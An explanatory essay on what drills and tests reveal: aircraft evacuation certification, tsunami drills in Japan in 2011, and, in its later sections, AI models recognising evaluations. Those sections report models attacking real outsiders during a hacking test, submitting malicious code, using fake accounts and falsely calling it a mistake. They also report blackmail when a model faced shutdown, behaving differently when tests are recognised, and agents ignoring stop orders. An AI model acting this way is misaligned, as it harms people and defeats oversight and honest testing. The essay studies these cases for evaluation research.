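The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* asks how many aircraft would have passed in scenarios taken from actual accidents. It also warns that crews may learn procedures that assume one exit of each pair will work. Regulators could reduce this problem without endangering more volunteers by keeping the standard test for comparison and requiring calculations for other combinations of exits. They would choose those combinations only after the manufacturer has fixed the design. There is no direct evidence that manufacturers have made aircraft less safe in order to pass, but the present rule would not reveal it if they had.

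### Seat size and the rule in 2026

The FAA has also used the test for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In 2018 the agency had no rule on seat width or the distance between rows and relied on the evacuation standard instead, Claims Journal reported. The passenger group Flyers Rights had asked it to set a minimum, arguing that cramped rows would slow people down, but the FAA refused. According to AVweb's *FAA Decides Not To Regulate Airline Seat Size*, the agency reasoned that people can leave even a tightly spaced row in less time than it takes for the exits to open and the aisle to clear.

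Most passengers can take longer to get out of their row without slowing the evacuation, because they would otherwise be standing in the aisle. But once the aisle is empty, every extra second that one of the last passengers needs to get out of a row adds a second to the evacuation. Flyers Rights also complained that the FAA's evidence seemed to come from slim, fit people. The FAA replied that it could not simulate every variable.

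Congress then ordered the FAA to set minimum seat dimensions. The agency ran simulated evacuations in Oklahoma City in 2019 and 2020, with 775 volunteers in a mock-up cabin, and found that the seat sizes then in use would not slow the evacuation of about 99% of Americans. The volunteers were able-bodied adults aged 60 or under. In 2022 the FAA's head told Congress that the results were useful but not necessarily definitive for everyone else. The certification test has no upper age limit, so it may represent passengers' ages better than the research meant to check it. The agency asked for public comments on seat dimensions from August to November 2022.

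In 2024 Congress ordered a wider study of evacuation standards, covering passengers' age, size and disabilities, their luggage, and the layout of the cabin. The study was due in May 2025 but was still unfinished a year later, according to Senators Duckworth and Baldwin. They also objected that Delta, United and American had reduced the minimum crew on some wide-body aircraft, leaving one flight attendant to manage two doors up to 19 feet (5.8 metres) apart. A test is little evidence of how well an aircraft can be evacuated with a smaller crew than the test used, unless someone also checks the new arrangement.

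The FAA proposed changes to its certification standards in June 2026. The proposed provisions on cabin layout and evacuation matter particularly to private and low-occupancy aircraft, according to *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a notice from the American aviation trade association NATA. As of September 2026, the FAA had not amended the conditions for the 90-second test since 2004.

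## Tsunami drills and the 2011 disaster in Japan

Large tsunamis struck the north-east coast of Japan in 1896 and 1933, and people there held drills to prepare for the next one. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves more than 10 metres high against that coast, and about 19,000 people died or went missing. The waves took half an hour or more to reach many communities, so people there had time to evacuate as they had practised.

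The results differed sharply, even within one district. In Unosumai, part of the city of Kamaishi, about 600 pupils from two schools near the sea reached high ground. Other residents of the district went to a building where they had held drills, and most of them died there. Further south, in the city of Ishinomaki, Okawa Elementary School's plan named no suitable refuge, and most of the pupils in its care died. Official maps placed all three schools and the building outside the expected tsunami flood zone.

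### The schools in Unosumai

Kamaishi's board of education had worked on disaster awareness since 2004 with Toshitaka Katada, a professor at Gunma University. Progress was slow at first. When an earthquake struck in 2006, fewer than 10% of the city's schoolchildren evacuated, according to the Embassy of Japan in Israel's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*.

Elementary schools spent 5 to 15 hours a year on tsunami lessons, Katada wrote in the Japanese magazine Wedge. Children learned not to put too much faith in hazard maps, which show only the areas that would flood under a particular forecast. They also learned to run, whatever the forecast, and to take responsibility for their own lives. A local saying, "tsunami tendenko", makes the same point, roughly that each person should flee without waiting for others. Katada and Kanai (2016), in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster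 Response Capacity*, call this teaching approach "attitude-oriented" because it emphasizes children's independence.

The schools also practised a fixed route. Junior high school pupils drilled with elementary pupils and learned to move elderly people in two-wheeled carts, according to the Government of Japan (2013). The drills normally ended at Gozaisho-no-Sato. On 11 March the pupils continued from there to higher ground, using four refuges in all, according to a visitors' guide from Japan's Reconstruction Agency. Later measurements showed that the water near the junior high school reached more than 11 metres, so pupils who stayed in the buildings would have been in great danger.

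Accounts differ on who started the evacuation. In a second article for Wedge, Katada writes that junior high school pupils left without being told to, because the earthquake had knocked out the school's intercom. Toriyabe (2018), a Japanese law journal article on the "miracle and tragedy" of Kamaishi, adds that the deputy head expected a tsunami and meant to order an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the power had failed. The pupils may have left first, but at least one adult in charge had also decided to evacuate.

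### Objections to the "miracle"

The press called the pupils' escape the "miracle of Kamaishi". Staff and pupils at the junior high school dislike the word because it makes their survival sound like luck, according to JAMCO's *The "Miracle" of Kamaishi* (2011), the synopsis of a television documentary.

Others might object that the lessons get too much credit. Across the city, 2,911 elementary and junior high school pupils survived and five died, a survival rate of 99.8%. But about 97% of all residents survived, with roughly 1,145 of some 40,000 dead or missing. Children also did better than adults in places that had never worked with Katada. Kazumi estimated that children's casualty rate in the disaster was about a quarter of the rate for all residents (cited in Katsube, 2013, a Japanese report on disaster prevention in schools). The earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when many children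 were still at school with teachers to lead them.

If Kamaishi's pupils had died at the same rate as the city's residents in general, about 83 would have died. At a quarter of that rate, about 21 would have. Five actually died, all of whom were absent or had already gone home. By this rough estimate, children elsewhere shared most of the pupils' advantage over other residents, and Kamaishi's particular advantage amounted to about 16 lives.

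That calculation probably undervalues what happened in Unosumai, because it averages over schools that were in very different amounts of danger. The best evidence that the lessons helped is that some 600 pupils left two schools that the maps showed as safe, and then left their usual refuge too. But this is only one case, the violent shaking was a much stronger cue than the 2006 earthquake had been, and nobody knows how many pupils would have gone as far without the lessons.

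Much of the story also comes from Katada, who advised the programme and had an interest in its success, but who writes that the five deaths make it impossible to call the programme a success with pride. Kamaishi City (2009) published a report on its tsunami education two years before the disaster, so the programme was not invented afterwards to explain the pupils' survival.

### A drill moved indoors

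The Unosumai disaster prevention centre opened on 1 February 2010. It was a two-storey building with a fire station and community rooms, 1.2 kilometres from the sea and 4.3 metres above sea level. According to Kamaishi City's inquiry report (2014), the centre got its misleading name because the city wanted to replace some worn-out offices and found it easier to borrow the money if the new building was for disaster prevention.

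The city had designated the centre as a place to stay after a disaster and as a first refuge from floods and landslides, but not from tsunamis. It had designated four tsunami refuges in the district, including the grounds of a shrine and the hill behind a temple. The city had published the list of these refuges, but it never told residents not to flee to the centre from a tsunami.

Few residents came to the yearly tsunami drills, and people complained about waiting outdoors in the cold. The neighbourhood disaster group's organizers wanted better attendance, and the centre would be easier for elderly and disabled residents to reach. The head of a neighbourhood association asked the city's disaster manager whether they could use the centre instead. The manager agreed, and nobody at city hall discussed it further.

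| Date | Event | People who went to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Tsunami from an earthquake in Chile | 34 |
| 23 May 2010 | City tsunami drill | 68 |
| 8 August 2010 | Neighbourhood disaster drill | 130 |
| 3 March 2011 | City tsunami drill | 101 |
| 9 March 2011 | Earthquake off the coast | 4 |
| 11 March 2011 | Tsunami | About 241 |

The drill on 3 March drew more people to the centre than to the shrine or the temple. Eight days later, two group leaders went round their streets telling residents to go to the centre, as they had in the drills. Many people walked there with relatives or neighbours, and some sat on benches outside until someone shouted that the tsunami was coming. The water rose almost to the ceiling of the upper floor, there were no stairs to the roof, and only 34 people survived.

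The total of 241 is an estimate. Bereaved families and city staff listed the dead and missing from the surrounding streets and removed those they knew had not gone to the centre. The list therefore probably includes some people who died elsewhere, and it may leave out victims from other districts. In 2012 the city had some evidence of only 163 people in the centre, including the survivors. About 79% of the people in the centre died if the lower total is correct, and about 86% if the higher one is.

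#### What the drills taught

Several survivors said they went to the centre because they had practised going there. One thought it was the refuge because the drill the week before had used it. Another knew that the shrine was the proper refuge but went to the centre anyway, partly because of the drills and partly because it felt safe to be where everyone else was. Even one of the group leaders, who thought high ground was better in a large tsunami, went to the centre with the others.

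Some organizers told the inquiry that they had meant the centre to be used only in drills and would have gone to the temple in a real tsunami. Residents could not have learned that from a drill in which everyone walked to the centre and went home.

The drills were one of several causes. After the earthquake in Chile, before anyone had held a drill at the centre, 34 people went there, evidently because of its name and convenient location. On 11 March the first official warning forecast a wave of 3 metres, and the sea wall was 6.4 metres high, so some residents thought the upper floor would stay dry. By the time forecasters raised the figure to more than 10 metres, the water had arrived. The inquiry lists all of these among the causes, along with the flood map, and concludes that the city could have prevented the disaster. The drills added a routine, with leaders who knew which doors to knock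 on and where to send people.

City officials also missed several warnings. After the Chilean earthquake, the manager of the community rooms emailed colleagues to point out that the centre was in an area that could flood, and to ask whether it should have let people in. Nobody took up the question. Officials recorded attendance at each drill at the centre, but did nothing about so many people practising in the wrong place.

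#### Attendance as a target

High attendance is good only if the drill teaches something useful:

effect of a drill = number of people attending × average change in each person's chance of reaching safety

Moving the Unosumai drill indoors raised attendance but probably made each attendee less likely to reach safety in a tsunami. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40 people climb to the shrine in a drill and each becomes 20 percentage points more likely to reach safety. The drill would then save eight people. If 100 people attend a drill in the hall and each becomes 20 points less likely to reach safety, the drill would lead to 20 more deaths. A manager who looked only at attendance would still prefer the drill in the hall.

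The inquiry's chairman, Tokumi Saito, suggested handing out shopping vouchers at the proper refuges. Vouchers would also raise attendance, but people would have to walk to the right place to collect them. They would not help people who can't climb a hill, a problem that moving the drill for everyone had hidden. Organizers would need to find those people helpers or a closer refuge that is high enough.

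Moving the drill indoors also kept people from practising in the cold, which they needed to prepare for. The last drill took place eight days before the tsunami, so anyone who fled to the hill on 11 March would have had to wait in the same cold. National guidelines cited by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications advise holding tsunami drills at least once a year, in different seasons and sometimes at night.

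### Okawa Elementary School

Okawa Elementary School stood between 1 and 1.5 metres above sea level, about 200 metres from the Kitakami River and 3.7 kilometres from the bay. The city's hazard map showed a tsunami stopping about 700 metres short of the school and listed the school as a usable refuge. The same set of maps listed it as unusable in a river flood.

According to the Sendai High Court's ruling, published by Courts of Japan, the pupils sheltered under their desks during the earthquake, then gathered in the schoolyard with 11 staff members. The principal was on leave. Relatives collected 27 of the 103 pupils, and the other 76 stayed in the yard for about 45 minutes.

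A steep hill, partly terraced in concrete, stood behind the school. The deputy head suggested climbing it, but the head of the local residents' association objected that the water would not come that far. Shortly after 3:30 p.m. the teachers led the pupils towards a patch of ground by the bridge, 6.7 metres above sea level. The tsunami caught them on the way and rose almost to the roof of the two-storey school. Four of the 76 pupils and one of the 11 staff survived.

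An easier slope than the one behind the school led to a wood more than 20 metres above sea level, where all the pupils had helped to plant trees in 2007. The forest road to the wood began about 700 metres from the school gate, and the climb from there took a few minutes. Even at half a metre a second, a group of small children could have walked the 700 metres in 23 minutes. If they had set off at 3 p.m., they would probably have reached the wood before the tsunami hit the school at 3:37.

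#### Two courts and two mistakes

The parents of 23 of the dead pupils sued the city and the prefecture. In 2016 the Sendai District Court found the teachers at fault for what they did on the day. It held that they should have chosen the hill after city vehicles drove past at about 3:30 calling on people to evacuate (The Japan Times, 2019). But the court rejected the parents' argument that the school had prepared badly (Japan Disasters Digital Archive, *Compensation finalized for families of pupils killed in tsunami*).

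The High Court disagreed about the preparations. It ruled that by the end of April 2010 the school should have revised its emergency manual to name a suitable refuge and a route to it, and that the city's board of education should have checked the manual and had it corrected. The families' award of about ¥1.44 billion became final in October 2019.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the school could have foreseen the danger. The High Court reasoned that even the magnitude 8.0 earthquake in the official forecast might break the river embankment, parts of which had sunk by about 80 centimetres in 1978. It did not expect the principal to predict a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. A Japanese analysis of the ruling, *大川小学校津波訴訟控訴審判決の教育法的分析*, cites four scholars who question this reasoning and one who supports the decision.

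Japanese law also requires principals to prepare staff for emergencies, for instance by holding drills. But a school can't practise going to a refuge if its plan doesn't name one. A drill can teach pupils to get under their desks and line up in the yard, as Okawa's pupils did on 11 March, and still leave teachers to decide during the emergency where to take them next. The official inquiry by the Okawa Elementary School accident committee (2014) linked the lack of preparation to the trouble in deciding where to go.

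One practice walk to the wood would have shown how long the youngest pupils took and revealed the disagreement with the neighbours before an emergency. The High Court thought the school had a duty to persuade residents that they were wrong to believe the district was safe. Excluding those at the school, 209 people were in the district after the earthquake, and 175 of them died.

### Rehearsing a route and rehearsing a judgement

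The residents of Unosumai and the pupils of its schools both went first to the places they knew from drills. The residents stayed there, but the pupils, who had also learned that the usual place might not be high enough, went further.

A fixed route lets people leave without first discussing where to go. Small children can learn it, and organizers can time it. It fails when the destination is unsafe or the way is blocked. People using their own judgement can adapt to these problems, but deciding takes time and they may be wrong, as was the man who told Okawa's deputy head that the water would not come.

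Kamaishi's pupils learned a default destination and a rule to leave it for higher ground if in doubt, which is much narrower advice than "think for yourself". The rule left little to argue about, and it was cautious because an unnecessary climb is only tiring, while stopping too low can be fatal.

An ordinary drill would not have shown whether the pupils had learned this. If the drill ended at Gozaisho-no-Sato, the time and headcount would be the same whether or not the pupils would go on in a real emergency. To test this, organizers could announce when the pupils arrive that the refuge is no longer safe, then watch who decides what to do and how soon the group moves. They would need to vary the announcement between drills, or the second refuge would become the end of a longer fixed route.

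### Were people who had drilled likelier to evacuate?

The three cases show what particular groups did, but surveys can compare people who had attended drills with people who had not. Nakamura, Yi and colleagues (2018) noted in *Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior* that nobody had yet investigated how well tsunami drills guide evacuation. They found that people who had taken part in drills were more likely to evacuate in 2011.

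This evidence is more encouraging than that from the World Trade Center, where surveys could not show that drills made people leave sooner. But residents choose whether to attend a tsunami drill, so those who attend may be careful people who would have evacuated anyway.

A hypothetical town of 100 people shows how large this effect could be. Thirty are careful, and 24 of them attend drills, compared with only 14 of the other 70. In a tsunami, 90% of the careful people and 50% of the others evacuate, and attending drills doesn't change either rate. About 75% of the people who attended drills would still evacuate, compared with 54% of those who didn't.

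| | Careful people | Others | Share who evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended drills | 24 | 14 | 75% |
| Did not attend | 6 | 56 | 54% |

A survey of this town would find that people who attended drills had about 2.6 times the odds of evacuating, even though the drills had no effect. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and distance from the sea, but it is much harder to measure how careful people are. Memory may add to the bias if people who evacuated are more likely to remember attending a drill.

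Other errors would make drills look less useful than they are. Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues, in *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, analysed a survey of 10,384 survivors and found that official warnings and the behaviour of people nearby influenced whether people left. If someone who has attended drills evacuates and a neighbour who never has follows, the drill has helped both of them, but a comparison of the two would show no benefit.

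Surveys of survivors also leave out the people who died or went missing. Yun and Hamada (2012) included them among the 1,153 cases in *Evacuation Behaviors in the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*. People who evacuated were more likely to survive, so persuading people to leave was generally worthwhile.

But "evacuated" is too broad a category to judge a drill by. Everyone who walked from home to the Unosumai centre had evacuated, and many had practised doing so. A survey of whether people left home would count these evacuations as successes for the drills, and only the 34 survivors could answer it.

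A fairer test would use chance to decide whom to encourage. A city could pick half of its coastal neighbourhoods at random and offer their residents vouchers for attending a drill. At the next tsunami warning, it would compare how many people in each half went to a proper refuge:

effect of attending = difference in the share reaching a refuge / difference in the share attending drills

Suppose that the vouchers raise attendance from 20% to 50%, and that 60% of people in the neighbourhoods with vouchers then reach a refuge, compared with 54% in the others. For people who came because of the vouchers, attending would have raised the chance of reaching a refuge by 6/30, or 20 percentage points. Careful people would be equally common in both sets of neighbourhoods, so they could not explain the difference. The estimate would be too high if people who stayed at home followed neighbours who had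 attended, or if the voucher offer alone reminded people of the danger. The city could run this test without waiting for a disaster, because smaller tsunamis also prompt warnings, as the one from Chile did a year before the centre flooded.

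## How AI systems behave when they recognise a test

Organisers keep the date of a drill secret because people may respond differently if they know an alarm is a drill. Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem. Before a model is released, they and outside institutes test how it behaves, for instance whether it will break rules to finish a task. The results are useful only if the model behaves much the same way in ordinary use.

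Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition, stated or internal, that somebody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that this recognition can distort a test in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test of its conduct, or badly because it recognizes a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. People who know that an alarm is a drill can also behave better or worse than they would in a real emergency.

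### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to find out whether an AI system recognises a test is to ask it. Li and colleagues gave 12 language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) records of 746 interactions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant to get something done or to measure performance. They scored each record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

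They summarized the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind, using 1,000 records from 61 sources. Their best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Because the two studies used different records and questions, the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

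Even a model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 makes many mistakes. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it can flag 80% of tests only by also flagging about 19% of real use. If one interaction in a thousand were a test, only about 0.4% of the flagged interactions would be tests. A model that behaved less carefully whenever it suspected a test would therefore often do so with real people.

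A model's answers also depend on what it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about the motive behind records from two sets of practical work tasks, it flagged at most 5% of them as tests. It flagged over 89% of the same records when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a test can consist of realistic work. Asking may also put the idea of a test into a model's reasoning, and nobody has established that models answer such questions honestly.

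Researchers can instead read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested, but it misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

The third method examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then calculated:

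direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator")

A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along this direction. In all six models studied, the score separated real chats from honesty-test questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Some of that separation could come from differences in subject and style.

Between 94% and 99.8% of the same models' responses to the honesty questions contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The correlation between the internal score and what a model wrote stayed below 0.19, but it could not have been high because the models mentioned tests so rarely. Even perfect agreement would give a correlation of only about 0.41 in the model that mentioned tests most often and 0.07 in the one that did so least. Still, in four of the six models, a random direction matched what the model wrote at least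 as well as the internal score did, so the score was a poor guide to what a model would write.

Heidari and colleagues also altered the activations, a technique called steering. Pushing them towards the "evaluator" side increased how much models mentioned tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects what models write about tests, but this result does not establish that it affects how they behave.

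### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence about behaviour comes from a test of AI models' hacking ability in late July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had each model try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

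In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for software that the target might download. It chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, submitted a malicious change, and created fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model said it was an honest mistake, pretended to fix it, and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

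Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" who belonged to the exercise. The students in Boland Hall made a similar error when they took a real fire for another prank, but they realised their mistake when they smelled smoke. AISI's researchers wanted to know what evidence would stop the model.

### Replays with more facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with another program simulating the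 internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. Twenty-five runs are too few to rule out a small effect, since a true rate of 86% could still produce this result.

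The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the attack's continuation fell to 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition evidently reduced attacks far more than information about who would be harmed did. A rate of 12% is still worrying, although the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that such limits would usually appear in the model's instructions, not in a summary of its earlier work, and a model might give them more weight there.

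Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

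Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks, but they lacked the training data to check.

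Anthropic found something similar when it investigated four other incidents in September 2026. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it. Investigators showed the outputs from that run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic had said in July that its models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on what the models wrote.

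In one result that differed from AISI's, Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replays when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The two incidents involved different targets and evidence, so the amount of proof needed to stop this model may vary.

### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

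| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

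The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) rarely or never attacked. They also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have recognized the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training contributed, while Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell the two explanations apart.

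The difficulty is easier to see if we split the observed attack rate into two parts, where r is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test:

observed rate = r × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose that a model attacks in 1% of all test runs, but never when it recognizes the test. If it recognizes half of the tests, it attacks in 2% of those it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes 95%, that rate rises to 20%, which would be alarming in real use. A perfect score is weaker evidence for the same reason. If Opus 5.5 had recognized 90% of its 300 runs as tests, only 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and 30 runs without an attack are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

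Some direct evidence supports the training explanation. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model reasoned with less bias on an evaluation it had not trained on. But a model might recognise that evaluation as a test too.

The low rates also depend on the scenario. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. In an exercise that Anthropic built to imitate the PyPI incident, with no permitted solution, they took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

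GPT-6 Astra often recognised the test but still behaved badly. It stated that its results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It may have attacked because it concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case the test overstates what it would do on the real internet. That is only partly reassuring, because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the victims existed, and models sometimes call real situations simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal use. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

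### Whether stated awareness changes behaviour

The best-known comparison comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

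That is a large gap, but it doesn't prove that recognizing the test prevented the blackmail. The model's own reasoning, rather than the researchers, determined which group each run fell into. Reasoning that was already heading away from blackmail may also have been more likely to call the scenario a test. Mythos 5's behavior gives reason to suspect this, since it described the maintainer as simulated more and more often as it continued the attack, although the evidence didn't support that.

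To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes too. Such experiments have given mixed results. The AISI replays changed what Mythos 5 said about its victim but not what it did. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). By contrast, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering the internal signals of awareness did change safety-related behaviour, including work in Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both findings can hold if the internal signal affects behaviour and the written statement is a by-product.

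Hua and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest demonstration of steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activations. They first trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they then steered it during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. They could verify the result because they had trained the difference into the model themselves. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance how it would behave with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that combining steering with edited prompts flipped the behaviour of small models in 71% of cases, but a changed response is not necessarily the one a real user would have received, because steering can disturb other things too. At high strengths, it made one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied return empty responses.

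### Whether silence means unawareness

Mythos 5 seldom mentioned while working that it might be in an alignment test, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. Mythos 5 had probably recognised some of the tests while working, but the question itself may have prompted some of the answers. The true rate of recognition during the work could be anywhere between 2% and 45%, or outside that range if the answers were not honest.

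A rise in how often a model says it is being tested is just as hard to interpret. Li and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model may have become better at spotting tests or merely more inclined to mention them. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model that recognised the tests equally often but did not mention it might have received a favourable report.

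*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 models and concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

### Whether more realistic tests help

AI tests contain many more giveaways than the Auckland library drills, and the tests' designers don't know all of them. In the study by Li and colleagues, three leading models gave a group of current tests an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that every answer pointed to a test.

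Li and colleagues took real conversations and had the model under test rewrite up to nine of the final messages, but traces of the model from the original conversation still affected the scores. Even a replay of a real incident may not be convincing enough. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model called them simulated too often.

Incidents have an advantage over planned tests of conduct, as false alarms do over drills, because nobody has staged them. In July 2026 AISI was trying to measure hacking skill, so there was no staged temptation for the model to notice. Anthropic admits that it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks, and that it had never run a test that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

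Developers can also search existing records for behaviour that nobody planned to test. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about, but no others as serious. Many of these transcripts came from tests and training, so the search is weaker evidence of how the models behave with customers.

A test on the live internet can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes the tests safer, but probably also easier for a model to recognise.

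## Designing probe orders for an AI-run organization

A probe order is a cheap, reversible instruction that an organization's principals (the people entitled to direct it, such as its owners) issue mainly to see whether the organization carries it out. For example, suppose a firm buys parts for a chain of repair shops, and AI agents choose the suppliers, place the orders and check the deliveries. The owners tell the firm to stop using Hartley, a supplier they have no complaint about, for two weeks. They want to find out whether the firm still changes what it does when told to, before they have a serious reason to need it to.

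Small AI-run organizations already exist. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a vending machine in San Francisco led to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that an AI manager at a store in the same city has fired an employee. Anthropic has given its AI shopkeeper software for tracking suppliers, deliveries and orders.

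Nobody appears to have published field results on probe orders, though there are anecdotes. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a company that Evan Ratliff set up as an experiment. Its agents often ignored commands to stop, or kept replying about why they were stopping, according to Gizmochina. Advice on designing probes must therefore rely on analogies with drills and on laboratory tests of AI agents, and some of it may prove wrong in practice.

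### Teaching the firm or testing it

The owners need to decide whether the probe is meant to train the firm or measure it. To train it, they would announce the exercise, watch the agents search for every place Hartley's name appears, and point out any they missed. To measure it, they would send the order and say nothing more until the two weeks were over. As with fire drills, the announced exercise should come first, to find mechanical faults such as a buying agent that never receives the owners' messages.

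"Training" an AI system can also mean adjusting the model itself on records of its behaviour. If the developer uses records of supplier pauses, the model may learn to obey those pauses but few other orders. Owners who want to keep measuring how the system responds to orders should leave some probes out of the training data.

### Making a probe look like an ordinary order

If real instructions come from the operations director at any time, the firm could easily spot a probe that always comes from the audit committee on the first Monday of the month. To avoid this, the owners can pick the date at random, copy the wording of past instructions and have the operations director send the probe.

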